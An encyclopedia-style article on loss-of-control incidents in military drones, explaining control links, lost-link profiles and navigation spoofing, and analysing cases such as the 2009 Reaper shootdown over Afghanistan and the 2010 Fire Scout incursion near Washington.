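# Loss-of-control incidents of uncrewed military aircraft

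## How an uncrewed aircraft is controlled and what happens when control fails

An uncrewed military aircraft, or drone, is either steered by radio from the ground or follows a route programmed before take-off, and many types can do both. Armed forces use drones for surveillance, for firing weapons and, increasingly, as weapons that destroy themselves on the target. Loss of control happens when a drone stops following its operators' commands or its programming.

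Known cases of lost control span many years and very different aircraft. In 2009 US fighters helped to bring down a runaway American Reaper over Afghanistan. In 2010 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, flew into restricted airspace around Washington. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, cites it as an aircraft that did not follow its stored instructions the way its crew expected. By May 2026 stray Ukrainian attack drones had hit a power-plant chimney in Estonia and empty fuel tanks in Latvia, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. What went wrong in each case depends on how people controlled the aircraft.

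### The control chain

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American surveillance and strike aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan and a take-off weight of up to 4,760 kg, is a good example of a remotely flown drone. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, its basic crew is a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. They sit in a ground control station, a room or container with consoles that show flight data and the view from the aircraft.

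Two radio paths connect the station to the aircraft. For take-off and landing, an antenna near the runway exchanges signals directly with the aircraft, which works only while no hill or horizon blocks the path between them. *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, an Air Combat Command planning document from the early years of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, put the range of this line-of-sight link at about 100 nautical miles (185 km). The horizon limits the range. Its distance in kilometres is roughly 3.6 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, so a drone at 3,000 metres drops out of sight a little short of 200 km away.

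Beyond that distance the crew controls the aircraft through a communications satellite, which adds a delay. Such satellites usually sit about 36,000 km above the equator. An order must travel up and back down, and the picture showing its effect must make the same trip in return, for a total of 144,000 km. That takes about half a second at the speed of light, plus processing time in the electronics. A pilot can change a heading with that delay, but landing in a gusty crosswind is harder. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011), by David Cenciotti, gives the delay as the reason a local crew lands the aircraft. Automation is reducing the need for a local crew. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, reported in *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch & Recovery for MQ-9B* (2019) that in its own demonstration a newer version had flown a complete mission with automatic take-off and landing and no local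 launch-and-recovery station.

The standard arrangement needs two crews. One, at an airfield near the area of operations, launches the aircraft and later lands it. The other, usually in the United States, controls it by satellite in between. Each hand-over also involves the instructions that the aircraft will follow if the connection breaks. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper crash on 6 May 2017 describes how the landing crew, after gaining control, had to pick a starting point on its own emergency route and send that route to the aircraft, overwriting the previous crew's. The only sign that the route had been sent was a message that appeared briefly on the pilot's lower display, and no checklist required the pilot to look for it.

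Whichever path the signal takes, a command link carries the crew's orders up to the aircraft, and a return link carries flight data and video down. Either link can fail on its own. A crew that loses only the return link can still steer but cannot see what the aircraft is doing. On the Reaper and Predator, only the loss of the command link makes the aircraft switch to its emergency route, so crews who lose the return link have orders to cut the command link themselves. This forces the aircraft onto a route they know.

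### How the aircraft works out its position

An emergency route is a list of coordinates, so the aircraft must work out its own position without an operator's help. Large drones combine two methods. Inertial navigation starts from a known point and adds up the readings of on-board motion sensors. It needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. In the simplest case, a sensor that reads acceleration too high by one ten-thousandth of gravity (0.001 metres per second squared) puts the computed position about 180 metres off after ten minutes and four times as far off after twenty. Satellite navigation, of which the American GPS is the best-known system, does not drift. The receiver compares how long timed signals take to arrive from several satellites some 20,000 km away and calculates its position. The signals travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the timing must be very precise,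 and they are very faint by the time they reach the receiver.

Jamming and spoofing both exploit the faintness of satellite signals. Jamming drowns the signal in radio noise, so the receiver cannot work out a position and the aircraft has to fall back on its inertial system, whose error grows over time. An enemy can jam the command link in the same way.

Spoofing sends imitation satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. The receiver may report nothing unusual, whereas jamming makes it report a fault. The natural defence is to compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject any that jumps, which catches a crude attack more easily than one that shifts the position slowly. Militaries class jamming and spoofing as electronic warfare, along with other uses of radio against an enemy's equipment.

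### The lost-link profile

When the link breaks, a remotely flown drone should follow its lost-link profile, a route and set of actions stored on board, which the US Air Force calls the emergency mission. Fern and her colleagues at NASA found that these profiles typically bring the aircraft back towards its base, where a crew can pick it up by line-of-sight radio, but vary widely between aircraft types and missions. According to *Lost Link*, on the flight-instructor site CFI Notebook, a sound plan includes at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight if the aircraft cannot be recovered. Some aircraft also switch their transponder, the device that identifies them on radar, to code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers.

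When the small RQ-7B Shadow loses its control link, it waits 15 seconds, then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" at no more than 2,000 feet (610 metres) above the ground and circles there, according to the procedure sheet *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*. If an hour passes without contact, the aircraft stops its engine and opens a parachute. This is a gentle form of flight termination, the deliberate ending of a flight by command or automatically. On other aircraft, flight termination means a crash or an explosive charge. The Shadow's parachute system will not operate below 500 feet or above 2,000 feet, which is presumably why the aircraft stays at or below 2,000 feet.

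Larger aircraft fly longer profiles. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a surveillance drone is cruising at 4,000 metres and 300 km/h with 300 kg of fuel when its command link fails at 14:00.

1. An on-board timer restarts whenever a valid command signal arrives. After 30 seconds without one, the flight computer treats the link as lost.
2. The drone climbs to 5,000 metres while it turns for the first stored waypoint. The height clears the mountains on the route and moves the radio horizon from about 230 km to about 250 km.
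3. It flies 300 km through three waypoints to a holding point near its base, arriving at about 15:00 with 240 kg of fuel.
4. It circles, burning 40 kg an hour, while the crew at the base points an antenna at it. If the link comes back, the crew lands it.
5. If the link does not come back, the drone leaves at 20:00 with 40 kg left, flies 30 km to a dry lake bed and circles above it until the engine stops, a little before 21:00. It crashes there, where its planners expected no people.

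The lost-link profile addresses only the loss of the link, so the engine, flight computer and navigation must still work. Its timer must be long enough to ignore a brief interruption but short enough to act in time, and its waypoints must suit the drone's location.

### Four kinds of failure

Incidents fall into four kinds, according to which part of this arrangement gave way:

1. The link fails and the profile works.
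2. The link fails and the profile also fails, or is wrong.
3. The link holds but the aircraft does not respond to it.
4. The aircraft follows its program with a false position.

When an aircraft loses its link and its lost-link profile works, there is strictly no loss of control, since the aircraft does what people programmed it to do. Such events seldom make news, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) mentions some in passing. The letter concerns a border-patrol drone, a civilian relative of the Reaper, that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. Air traffic controllers told investigators that the drone had lost its link before and had flown itself back to the airport it came from, and that in some of those cases they learned of its return only when the pilot told them. Fern and her colleagues tested how a lost link affects controllers. Twelve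 retired controllers handled simulated traffic near Los Angeles while one drone lost its link and then, depending on the run, turned for home after one minute, turned after eight, or kept to its planned course. None of these runs differed significantly from an uneventful one in workload or in how often aircraft came too close to each other. The experiment was small, and the controllers knew in general terms what drones do without a link, but the result is consistent with the idea that a lost link is manageable when everyone can predict the route.

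In May 2017 a Reaper crashed after flying an outdated profile. Another Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out the aircraft's return link on its final approach. The crew cut the command link, as the procedure required, to force the aircraft onto the emergency route that the pilot believed he had loaded. That route had never reached the aircraft, so it flew the previous crew's route. The early waypoints of that route lay far back in the mission area because the previous crew, following common practice, had not deleted the points already passed. The same waypoints switched off the transmitter that the landing crew needed to find the aircraft. The satellite crew could not take over because the landing crew had already shut down the aircraft's satellite modem to get ahead on its checklists. After two hours and 13 minutes the Reaper ran out of fuel and crashed, although every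 device on board had worked. The invented drone above would also run out of fuel if it had a stale waypoint 900 km behind it, because the 1,800 km detour takes six hours and it has fuel for five.

Other profiles fail because the aircraft can no longer fly them. A Predator whose flight computer failed in January 2016 headed for a waypoint that nobody had entered and descended into the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) attributes this to a corrupted emergency mission that the aircraft loaded while its computer was failing. A U.S. Air Force board found that an engine fire in June 2015 caused another Predator to lose its link, flight controls and thrust together. Without an engine, it could not fly a profile. Crews can also fail to set an emergency mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper whose crew had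 not set one before the battery gave out; the aircraft circled over water for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports only that a Predator that lost its satellite link over south-eastern Turkey in August 2017 never attempted its emergency mission.

From the console, an aircraft that does not respond over a working link looks the same as one whose command link has broken. In January 2016, a Predator crew kept receiving video of a slow descent while the aircraft did not respond to changes in throttle, speed or altitude. The crew muted their command link, which was the right move if the aircraft could still fly its lost-link profile, but nothing changed. Using data the crew did not have, investigators later judged that the command link had most likely dropped when the computer reset, which would make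 this a case of a broken command link.

Two more Predator crashes from 2016 are borderline cases because the command link worked while the return link did not. In February, a crew with a useless return link did not follow the checklist for that situation and kept sending commands. The aircraft followed them into a spin and never began its emergency route, according to a U.S. Air Force summary. In March, the pilot's console froze and the link dropped, and the aircraft correctly started its emergency route. The crew moved control to the second console, where the lever that had controlled the camera zoom now controlled the throttle and was fully back, at idle. Then only the command link came back. The aircraft left its emergency route, resumed its old heading and descended to hold its speed without power, while the crew believed that it was flying itself home. The U.S. Air Force investigators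 wrote that the aircraft had been "commanded in the blind". They did not count the loss of the return link as a significant factor because it happened so often.

A false position defeats all of these safeguards at once. If spoofing makes the receiver compute a position 10 km east of the true one, the drone steers until the computed position matches its waypoint and arrives 10 km west of it. Its holding point, its crash site and any geofence (a stored boundary it is programmed not to cross) shift by the same distance. This can happen even when the link and the program work properly. A crew watching video might notice that the landscape does not match the map.

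### Drones that fly without a crew

A one-way attack drone has no such crew. It is usually a cheap aircraft with an explosive charge. Its operators load a list of coordinates ending at the target, launch it and leave it to navigate. Many have little or no link after launch, though some carry a radio or a mobile-phone modem. A drone without a link has no lost-link profile, and it would have no use for a holding point or friendly runway because it is not built to return. It can still suffer a mechanical failure or navigate from a wrong position.

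The consequences also differ, because a Reaper that loses its link should fly to a place chosen for safety, while an attack drone's stored destination is a target. If a false position diverts the attack drone, it takes its explosives with it, and its operators may learn of the error only when another country does. Near a border, a small error can be enough to take a drone into another country. A drone flying at 150 km/h on a heading ten degrees wrong is 26 km off its route after an hour, and in 2026 Ukrainian drones bound for Russia's Baltic ports flew close to the borders of Finland and the three Baltic states. Ukrainian officials apologised for the drones that strayed and blamed Russian electronic interference. At least one came down undetected in Lithuania with its explosives.

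### Kinds of evidence

Official announcements are usually the earliest evidence, and they are short. When a Predator vanished in May 2009, Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) reported in one paragraph that the return link had failed, nobody had found the aircraft, and the investigator had ruled out weather, crew and maintenance without finding a cause. Press reports add detail but often date from before anyone has examined the aircraft. After the Nogales crash, the journalist Graham Warwick accurately reported that the border agency was asking why the drone had not come down where it was programmed to after losing communications. The NTSB later traced the crash to a pilot who had switched consoles without using the checklist and so shut off the fuel.

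Formal accident investigations provide the most detail, but investigators often don't have the aircraft. Nobody recovered the Predator lost in January 2016, and its manufacturer could not establish why the computer had failed. Another disappeared in September 2017, and a U.S. Air Force board could conclude little more than that the link had been lost and not restored. These boards decide on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a cause is more likely than not, and U.S. law bars the use of their opinions as evidence in court. Fleet statistics cover every serious accident, but they classify accidents by cost and damage, so they include hard landings but leave out cases where a drone flies out of control and returns safely.

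Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but only under conditions the experimenters chose, often with an aircraft they know well. Rival claims, as when one government says it captured a drone and another says the drone malfunctioned, come from parties with a stake in the answer, and outsiders rarely get to inspect the hardware. Wartime records have the same problems on a larger scale. A wreck shows where a drone ended up, but seldom whether a fault, jamming, spoofing or an order sent it there. Design rules and tests describe what an aircraft should do when control fails, but it may be set up to do something else. The drone at Nogales, for example, had an approved lost-link profile for flying to a set location and holding there, but its operators had loaded a different one, and the air traffic controllers responsible for that airspace knew neither.

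## The 2009 Reaper shootdown and the 2010 Fire Scout incursion

In September 2009 a Reaper stopped responding to its crew over Afghanistan, and in August 2010 a Fire Scout helicopter did the same over Maryland. Both should have flown a safe lost-link profile, but the Reaper headed for a foreign border and the Fire Scout for Washington. An American fighter attacked the Reaper, and commanders were about to launch fighters towards the Fire Scout when its crew regained control. The Air Force and the Navy both said they would investigate, but neither appears to have published a report. What is known about the causes therefore comes from short statements, officers' remarks to reporters and one large leak.

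### The Reaper over northern Afghanistan

The first public account came out on the day of the loss, 13 September 2009. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), an MQ-9 on a combat mission crashed at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time after its operators lost "positive control" of it. When the aircraft stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, a crewed Air Force aircraft "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" in a remote part of the north. The Reaper hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage. The U.S. Air Force posted the same text on its website as *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, which ends with a statement that a board will investigate.

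The statement does not identify the crewed aircraft, its weapon, the border or the reason for the failure. An Air Force spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, supplied some of these details within days. Harwood (2009), in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, reported that the Air Force had sent an F-15E, a two-seat fighter-bomber, after every attempt to restore communication had failed. The F-15E fired one Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile, which caused the Reaper to crash. Harwood explained "positive control" as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. Hartnett would not speculate about the cause but said that no Reaper had crashed through loss of control before.

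Some early coverage was less reliable. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), published three days after the crash, treated the fighter's role as something the Air Force had withheld, although the first statement had disclosed it indirectly. It also placed the crash in western Afghanistan. The official location, in the north, fits better with later accounts that the aircraft was heading for Tajikistan, since flying north from western Afghanistan would have taken it to Turkmenistan.

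The Reaper's proximity to the Tajik border and the last minutes of its flight became public in July 2010, when WikiLeaks released a collection of secret American military reports from the war. The National put the collection at 92,000 documents, dated from January 2004 to December 2009, and reported that WikiLeaks had given them to the New York Times, the Guardian and Der Spiegel. Reporters at the New York Times found the Reaper incident among them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarised their account. Controllers in the United States tried repeatedly to regain control of the armed aircraft and could not, so as a last resort an F-15E took off from Bagram Airfield, north of Kabul. Its Sidewinder missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller, "having regained control at the last minute", then deliberately steered the Reaper into a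 remote Afghan mountainside.

#### What brought it down

If the leaked account is right, the missile and the crew both contributed to the crash, and "helped bring down" is accurate. Hartnett's version is compatible with that account. A Reaper has a single engine and can only glide without it, so once the missile had hit, the aircraft was going to crash somewhere. The crew could still choose where, which mattered because the Reaper could have glided across the border if it was close enough. Even a poor glider that moves ten metres forward for each metre it sinks covers 60 km from a height of 6,000 metres.

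The leaked account is somewhat credible because soldiers wrote the underlying report for their own use and had no one to reassure. However, it reached the public at third hand, through a newspaper and then a magazine, and military logs from the first hours of an incident often contain mistakes. It is also unclear whether the controller recovered the link before or after the missile struck. If before, the recovery came just too late to call off the shot. If after, the hit might have helped restore the link, for example by interrupting the power and restarting some of the electronics, but this is a guess. Later retellings leave out the crew. A Washington Post article that the Daily Herald carried in 2014 describes the Reaper flying uncontrolled across the country until American fighter jets shot it down.

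#### The time available

A Reaper cruises at roughly 300 km/h. Bagram is about 250 km from the nearest stretch of the Tajik border, so a fighter that took ten minutes to get off the ground and then flew at 900 km/h would reach the border after about 27 minutes. The Reaper would cover more than 130 km in that time. To intercept it at the border, commanders would have to order the launch while the drone was still that far inside Afghanistan, when its crew would want more time to restore the link. A fighter already in the air, or an interception further south, would ease the problem. The Air Force has not said when the crew lost control or where the Reaper was at the time, so it is impossible to tell how narrow the margin was.

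Letting the drone go would have sent an armed American aircraft and its data into another country's airspace with nobody in control, and it would have come down wherever its fuel ran out. Crews can erase the data on a Reaper or Predator by remote command, but Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) noted that the command may not get through when the link is dead.

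#### Why the profile did not bring it back

Lost links were common on both types, as Popular Science also noted, and pilots constantly updated the stored pattern that the aircraft should fly without them. A broken link therefore does not explain a Reaper on its way to Tajikistan. Four explanations fit the public facts:

1. The aircraft never switched to its emergency route because it was still receiving a command signal. Nobody has said whether the crew cut the command link to force the change.
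2. The flight computer failed in such a way that the aircraft ignored both its crew and its stored route while the autopilot held the last heading. The late recovery fits this well, since a computer that restarts can begin accepting commands again.
3. The aircraft was flying its emergency route, and the route was wrong. A mistyped or outdated waypoint in the far north would have produced a steady course towards the border. The Reaper that crashed in May 2017 after following an earlier crew's route shows that this can happen to a healthy aircraft.
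4. The crew had not loaded an emergency route. This is the weakest of the four, because the Reaper known to have been in that position circled until its fuel ran out. The software of 2009 may have behaved differently, though.

Enemy jamming could have broken the link, but it would not account for the course, and none of the accounts mentions it.

The Reaper's heading when the crew lost control would help to separate these explanations. If it was already flying north, it may have carried on, which points to the first or second. If it turned north afterwards, something on board steered it there, and a bad waypoint becomes the most likely cause. An investigation board would normally have the ground control station's records, which should show which half of the link failed, when it came back and what route the crew had sent, so the board could settle most of this without the wreck.

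The Air Force published board findings on cheaper aircraft at the time. Nine days after the shootdown, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) summarised the inquiry into a $3.9 million Predator that had vanished in May, and in November the service did the same for one worth $4.6 million. A Reaper cost about $13 million, based on Harwood's figure of $53.3 million for a set of four with sensors. Yet The Nation's *The ‘Crash and Burn’ Future of Drone Warfare* found the shootdown missing from Air Force records of more than seventy drone crashes. According to the article, the records covered only crashes the service had investigated under a rigid set of rules. Those rules may not have applied because the Air Force had destroyed this aircraft on purpose, or the promised board may have met and kept its findings secret.

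### The Fire Scout near Washington

The Fire Scout case is better documented, partly because the Navy recovered its aircraft the same day. The MQ-8B is nearly 24 feet (7 metres) long and weighs up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), and the Navy was testing it for surveillance from ships. On 2 August 2010 one took off from the naval air station at Patuxent River in southern Maryland. According to a Navy statement reported by FlightGlobal (2010), operators lost contact about 75 minutes into the flight. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after moving to another ground control station. The Navy blamed "a software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures".

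The public learned of the incursion only later that month, when the New York Times reported it. A Navy spokesman, Lieutenant Myers Vasquez, then gave more detail. The helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an outlying part of the air station, and the crew had no communication with it for about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. It landed at Webster Field after the crew regained control.

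#### How far it went

Published accounts disagree on how far the Fire Scout flew. Captain Tim Dunigan, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that it flew 23 miles north or north-west, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* repeated his statement. FlightGlobal printed "32km (20nm)", but 20 nautical miles is 23 statute miles, or 37 km. Since 32 km equals 20 statute miles, somebody probably converted the nautical miles as if they were statute miles.

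Sources also differ on how long the helicopter was out of control. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30 minutes, compared with the Navy's 20. Over 37 km, those times imply average speeds of 74 km/h and 111 km/h. A Fire Scout can fly at either speed, so the distance does not show which time is right, but the 20-minute figure comes from the Navy's own spokesman.

Phelps, in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, put the helicopter at 2,000 feet (610 metres) in the outer ring of the capital's Flight Restricted Zone, with no reported conflicts with other aircraft. Phelps probably named the wrong zone, since the Flight Restricted Zone is the inner area, reaching only about 15 nautical miles from Reagan National Airport. The Navy's statement, as relayed by the blog Christian Fighter Pilot, placed the incursion in the Air Defense Identification Zone,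 the much wider ring around it. Vasquez said the aircraft was about 40 miles (64 km) from Washington. That figure must be rounded, since the wider ring has a radius of about 56 km, and it suggests that the Fire Scout had barely crossed the edge.

CBS News, citing federal figures, reported that aircraft had entered the restricted airspace about twice a day since the attacks of September 2001. Controllers can usually reach a stray pilot by radio, but in this case even the Navy could not communicate with the helicopter. The Navy could still tell others what the aircraft was. It stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, and the helicopter's transponder was sending the code for lost communications.

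#### How close fighters came to being sent

Admiral James Winnefeld, then head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards American and Canadian airspace, was in the operations centre when the link failed. In September, according to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, he said the military could let the helicopter fly over the capital region, let it run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field", or shoot it down, which nobody wanted to do over a populated area. Fighters were about to launch when the Navy regained control.

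AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) confirms that NORAD was on the verge of sending F-16s, but its headline overstates what Admiral Winnefeld said. He told reporters that the military was "not close" to shooting the aircraft down. A fighter sent to intercept the helicopter would first have identified and followed it, and firing would have required a separate order. The claim that the Fire Scout was almost shot down, which UAS Vision still carried in 2011, confuses the decision to send fighters with the decision to fire.

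Winnefeld's option of letting the helicopter run out of fuel and come down in a farmer's field was not very promising. At 111 km/h it would have covered the remaining 64 km in about 35 minutes. According to a 2011 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the Fire Scout's specification called for three hours on station 110 nautical miles from base, in addition to the flights out and back. If this one had taken off with full tanks and met the specification, it had at least another 85 minutes of fuel when the crew recovered it, enough for more than 150 km. On the heading Winnefeld described, straight for the heart of the region, it would have passed over the city before the fuel ran out. The F-16s would also have had difficulty, because they cannot fly as slowly as 111 km/h. Winnefeld was considering a slower, lighter crewed aircraft for guarding large public events because he considered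 F-16s too fast for some missions.

#### Why the profile did not bring it back

Navy commander Danny Hernandez told the New York Times that the Fire Scout was programmed to return to the airfield at once and land safely if it lost contact. "That did not happen as planned," he said, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Rear Admiral William Shannon, who oversaw the Navy's uncrewed aircraft programmes, called the fault a "software logic flaw". The Register's summary of Aviation Week's reporting gives the most specific explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. The article describes the operators' command as unfortunate and says they were not to blame.

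The Navy has not published the sequence in detail, but the reported facts fit an error that programmers call a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. It could have gone like this:

1. The link fails, and the on-board timer runs out.
2. The software sets the transponder to the lost-communications code and starts preparing the route home.
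3. One more command gets through. The software treats it as a sign that the crew is back and cancels the route.
4. The link fails for good. The software has already handled one lost link and does not start the routine again, so the helicopter flies on.

The transponder code slightly supports this reading, because part of the system had evidently reacted to the lost link while the part that chose the route had not, or had stopped doing so. Such an error can also go undetected through long testing, because it appears only if a command arrives within a very short interval. The Navy stressed that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and Vasquez said nothing similar had ever happened. This is limited reassurance, since the lost-link routine runs only when the link fails, and those hours may have included only a handful of chances for the flaw to appear.

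It is unclear whether the helicopter held its course or changed it. The Register describes it as "continuing on course", which is what one would expect if the software had merely cancelled the route home. FlightGlobal reports that it veered north-west. If it turned after the link broke, something gave it the new heading, perhaps the late command itself. In that case the software also carried out a command, besides dropping its instructions, and kept following it when nobody could correct the result.

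The Navy's explanation covers only the lost-link profile, not why the link failed. The operators regained control when they changed ground stations, which suggests that the fault was in the first station or its radio rather than in the helicopter. In June 2011, Pentagon testers called the Fire Scout's data links fragile and reported that more than half of its missions had failed, according to Defense One's *Fire Scouts in theater outshine test performances* (2011). The Navy replied that the helicopters had performed well on deployment, flying more than 1,000 hours. DOT&E's annual assessment for 2011 again listed data-link reliability among the faults to correct before wider use. None of this proves what went wrong on 2 August, but an aircraft with a fragile link will often need its lost-link routine, and the Fire Scout's routine was flawed.

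In another incident in the same June 2011 testers' report, an operator's headset wire reportedly pressed the space bar and set off the helicopter's self-destruct mechanism. Christian Fighter Pilot thought the press coverage sensationalised, but both incidents raise the question of how easily the control system accepted an input that nobody meant to send at that moment.

#### The grounding and the fix

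Fire Scout flights stopped pending an investigation, according to Dunigan in Aviation Week's *Fire Scout Grounded After Lost Comms Incident*. By late August the Navy said it had identified the fault, imposed operating restrictions to prevent a repeat and written a software modification. It expected to resume flights in early September. The date of the first flight afterwards is not public, but Shephard Media's *Fire Scout operates across the US* reports that Fire Scouts were flying from Webster Field and three other places on 18 November, evidently in the same year.

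It is harder to establish whether the modification worked. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010), which covers the programme up to the end of December, lists Dunigan as the responsible officer. Its summary does not mention the August flight. It reports "no significant software issues at this time", but also says that the Fire Scout would need a further software version to correct deficiencies found in flight testing. An outside reader cannot tell whether the lost-link fault was one of those deficiencies or whether the Navy had already corrected it.

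The incident came while the military was pressing the FAA to let it fly drones more freely over the United States. Winnefeld conceded that a drone wandering out of its airspace "certainly doesn't help our case". The process continued, however, and Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reported that the FAA had meanwhile allowed the Army to fly its Grey Eagle drone outside restricted airspace in southern California, at night only, with ground radar to watch for other aircraft and an FAA representative in the control centre.

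The Navy's investigation produced a report, but the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, wrote after a 2014 Washington Post series on drone accidents that the Navy had kept the incident secret and still refused to release its findings. The military also refused to give the newspaper details of near-misses or of crashes costing less than $2 million, and the usual accident records don't cover a helicopter that strays and lands undamaged. The report should show why the first ground station lost contact, what the late command was and whether it made the helicopter turn. It might also show whether engineers reproduced the fault before they changed the software, which would be the best evidence that the change removed it.

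## Other runaway drones known from press reports and brief statements

After the Fire Scout landed, the Navy could examine it and identify a fault, but few owners of runaway drones have told the public as much. Seven other cases between 1956 and 2024 have enough evidence behind them to count as probable losses of control. The Navy released a redacted investigation report on one of them, in which a target drone hit an American cruiser in 2013. For the other six, outsiders have had to rely on films, wreckage and spokesmen's remarks.

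### The Shadow that flew from Arizona to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, American soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7B Shadow. DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), an article republished by a US defence information centre, gives the launch time as 17:16 and reports that the link failed almost immediately afterwards. The Army searched, found nothing and assumed that the aircraft had disintegrated on hitting the ground nearby, according to the statement in FighterSweep's *$1.5 Million Army Shadow Drone Goes MIA in Arizona!* (2017). On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles (roughly 1,000 km) from the launch site, and it was missing a wing, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

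Fortune (2017) contrasted that distance with the Shadow's normal range of 77 miles (124 km), which is probably limited by the radio link rather than by fuel. A Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. It would cover 1,000 km in that time at an average of 111 to 125 km/h, an ordinary speed for the type, so this one most likely flew until it ran out of fuel. It would then have come down between about 1:00 and 2:30 a.m. Darkness may be why nobody reported a 200 kg aircraft crossing the south-western United States.

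The course is harder to explain. The Shadow should have flown to its holding point and come down by parachute. Instead, it turned 90 degrees to the north after the soldiers lost contact, according to an account relayed by SOFREP, a military news site. Paul Stevenson, an Army aviation spokesman, said these aircraft usually fly with a preset bearing and altitude. An autopilot that held its last settings would explain a long straight flight, but not the turn. A wrong holding point would explain both, since the aircraft would turn towards it and keep going. SOFREP raised the possibility that the turn had kept the drone out of Mexico. A geofence could cause a turn like that, but would not then send the aircraft to Colorado.

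The aircraft's altitude is also odd, because Evergreen, where the hiker found the Shadow, is some 700 metres higher than Fort Huachuca. If the link failed just after launch, the aircraft kept climbing with no one controlling it. The Army was still investigating the lost connection when KGUN 9 published *Fort Huachuca finds missing drone in Colorado*, and it does not appear to have released a result.

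### The Bayraktar over Kyiv

On 4 May 2023, people in Kyiv filmed air defences firing at a drone over the city. The firing began at about 20:00 and lasted 15 to 20 minutes before the aircraft fell, according to The Aviationist (2023). Some viewers suspected a Russian Korsar, which looks very similar to the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made armed drone that Ukraine flies. Others recognised a TB2 and assumed that the gunners had made a mistake.

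The Ukrainian Air Force then announced that it had deliberately shot down its own drone. According to its statement, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023), the TB2 had "lost control" during a scheduled flight in the Kyiv region. Commanders sent mobile fire groups, which hunt drones with light weapons, because an uncontrolled aircraft over the capital could have "undesirable consequences". The Air Force suspected a technical malfunction, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces*. Its spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, later said that experts did not yet know the cause, according to Espreso's *Air Force comments on shooting down Ukrainian Bayraktar over Kyiv*.

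An air force that has shot down its own drone by mistake has a motive to claim afterwards that the drone was out of control. The length of the shooting is evidence against a false claim here, because a crew still in command would have had at least 15 minutes to steer the drone away or get the gunners to stop. A stray drone was also unusually troublesome at the time because Russia was striking Kyiv in retaliation for a drone attack on the Kremlin the day before, and defenders had to work out whether each aircraft overhead was an enemy. Waiting for the drone to come down was unattractive because a TB2 can stay up for about a day.

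The Air Force has not said whether the link, the flight computer or something else failed, or why the aircraft did not fly home by itself. Jamming by Kyiv's own defences could have cut the link and satellite navigation together, leaving the drone without crew control or a reliable position, but this is a guess that no official has mentioned.

Ukraine may have had another such case that year. *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after 2021 crash*, by the British drone-tracking group Drone Wars UK, counts two TB2s in 2023 that Ukrainian operators lost control of and had shot down. The other is probably one that fell in the Kharkiv region on 23 February. The group's own crash list attributes that loss to friendly fire, which would look the same from the ground as a deliberate shootdown.

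### The Russian stealth drone

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik over eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is a fighter-sized flying wing, still in development, shaped to be hard to see on radar. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) describes the weapon as a short-range air-to-air missile. The wreck fell near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory.

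ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* credited Ukrainian forces with shooting down a crewed Russian aircraft, but a source in the Ukrainian military later told RBC-Ukraine that the Russians had hit one of their own aircraft.

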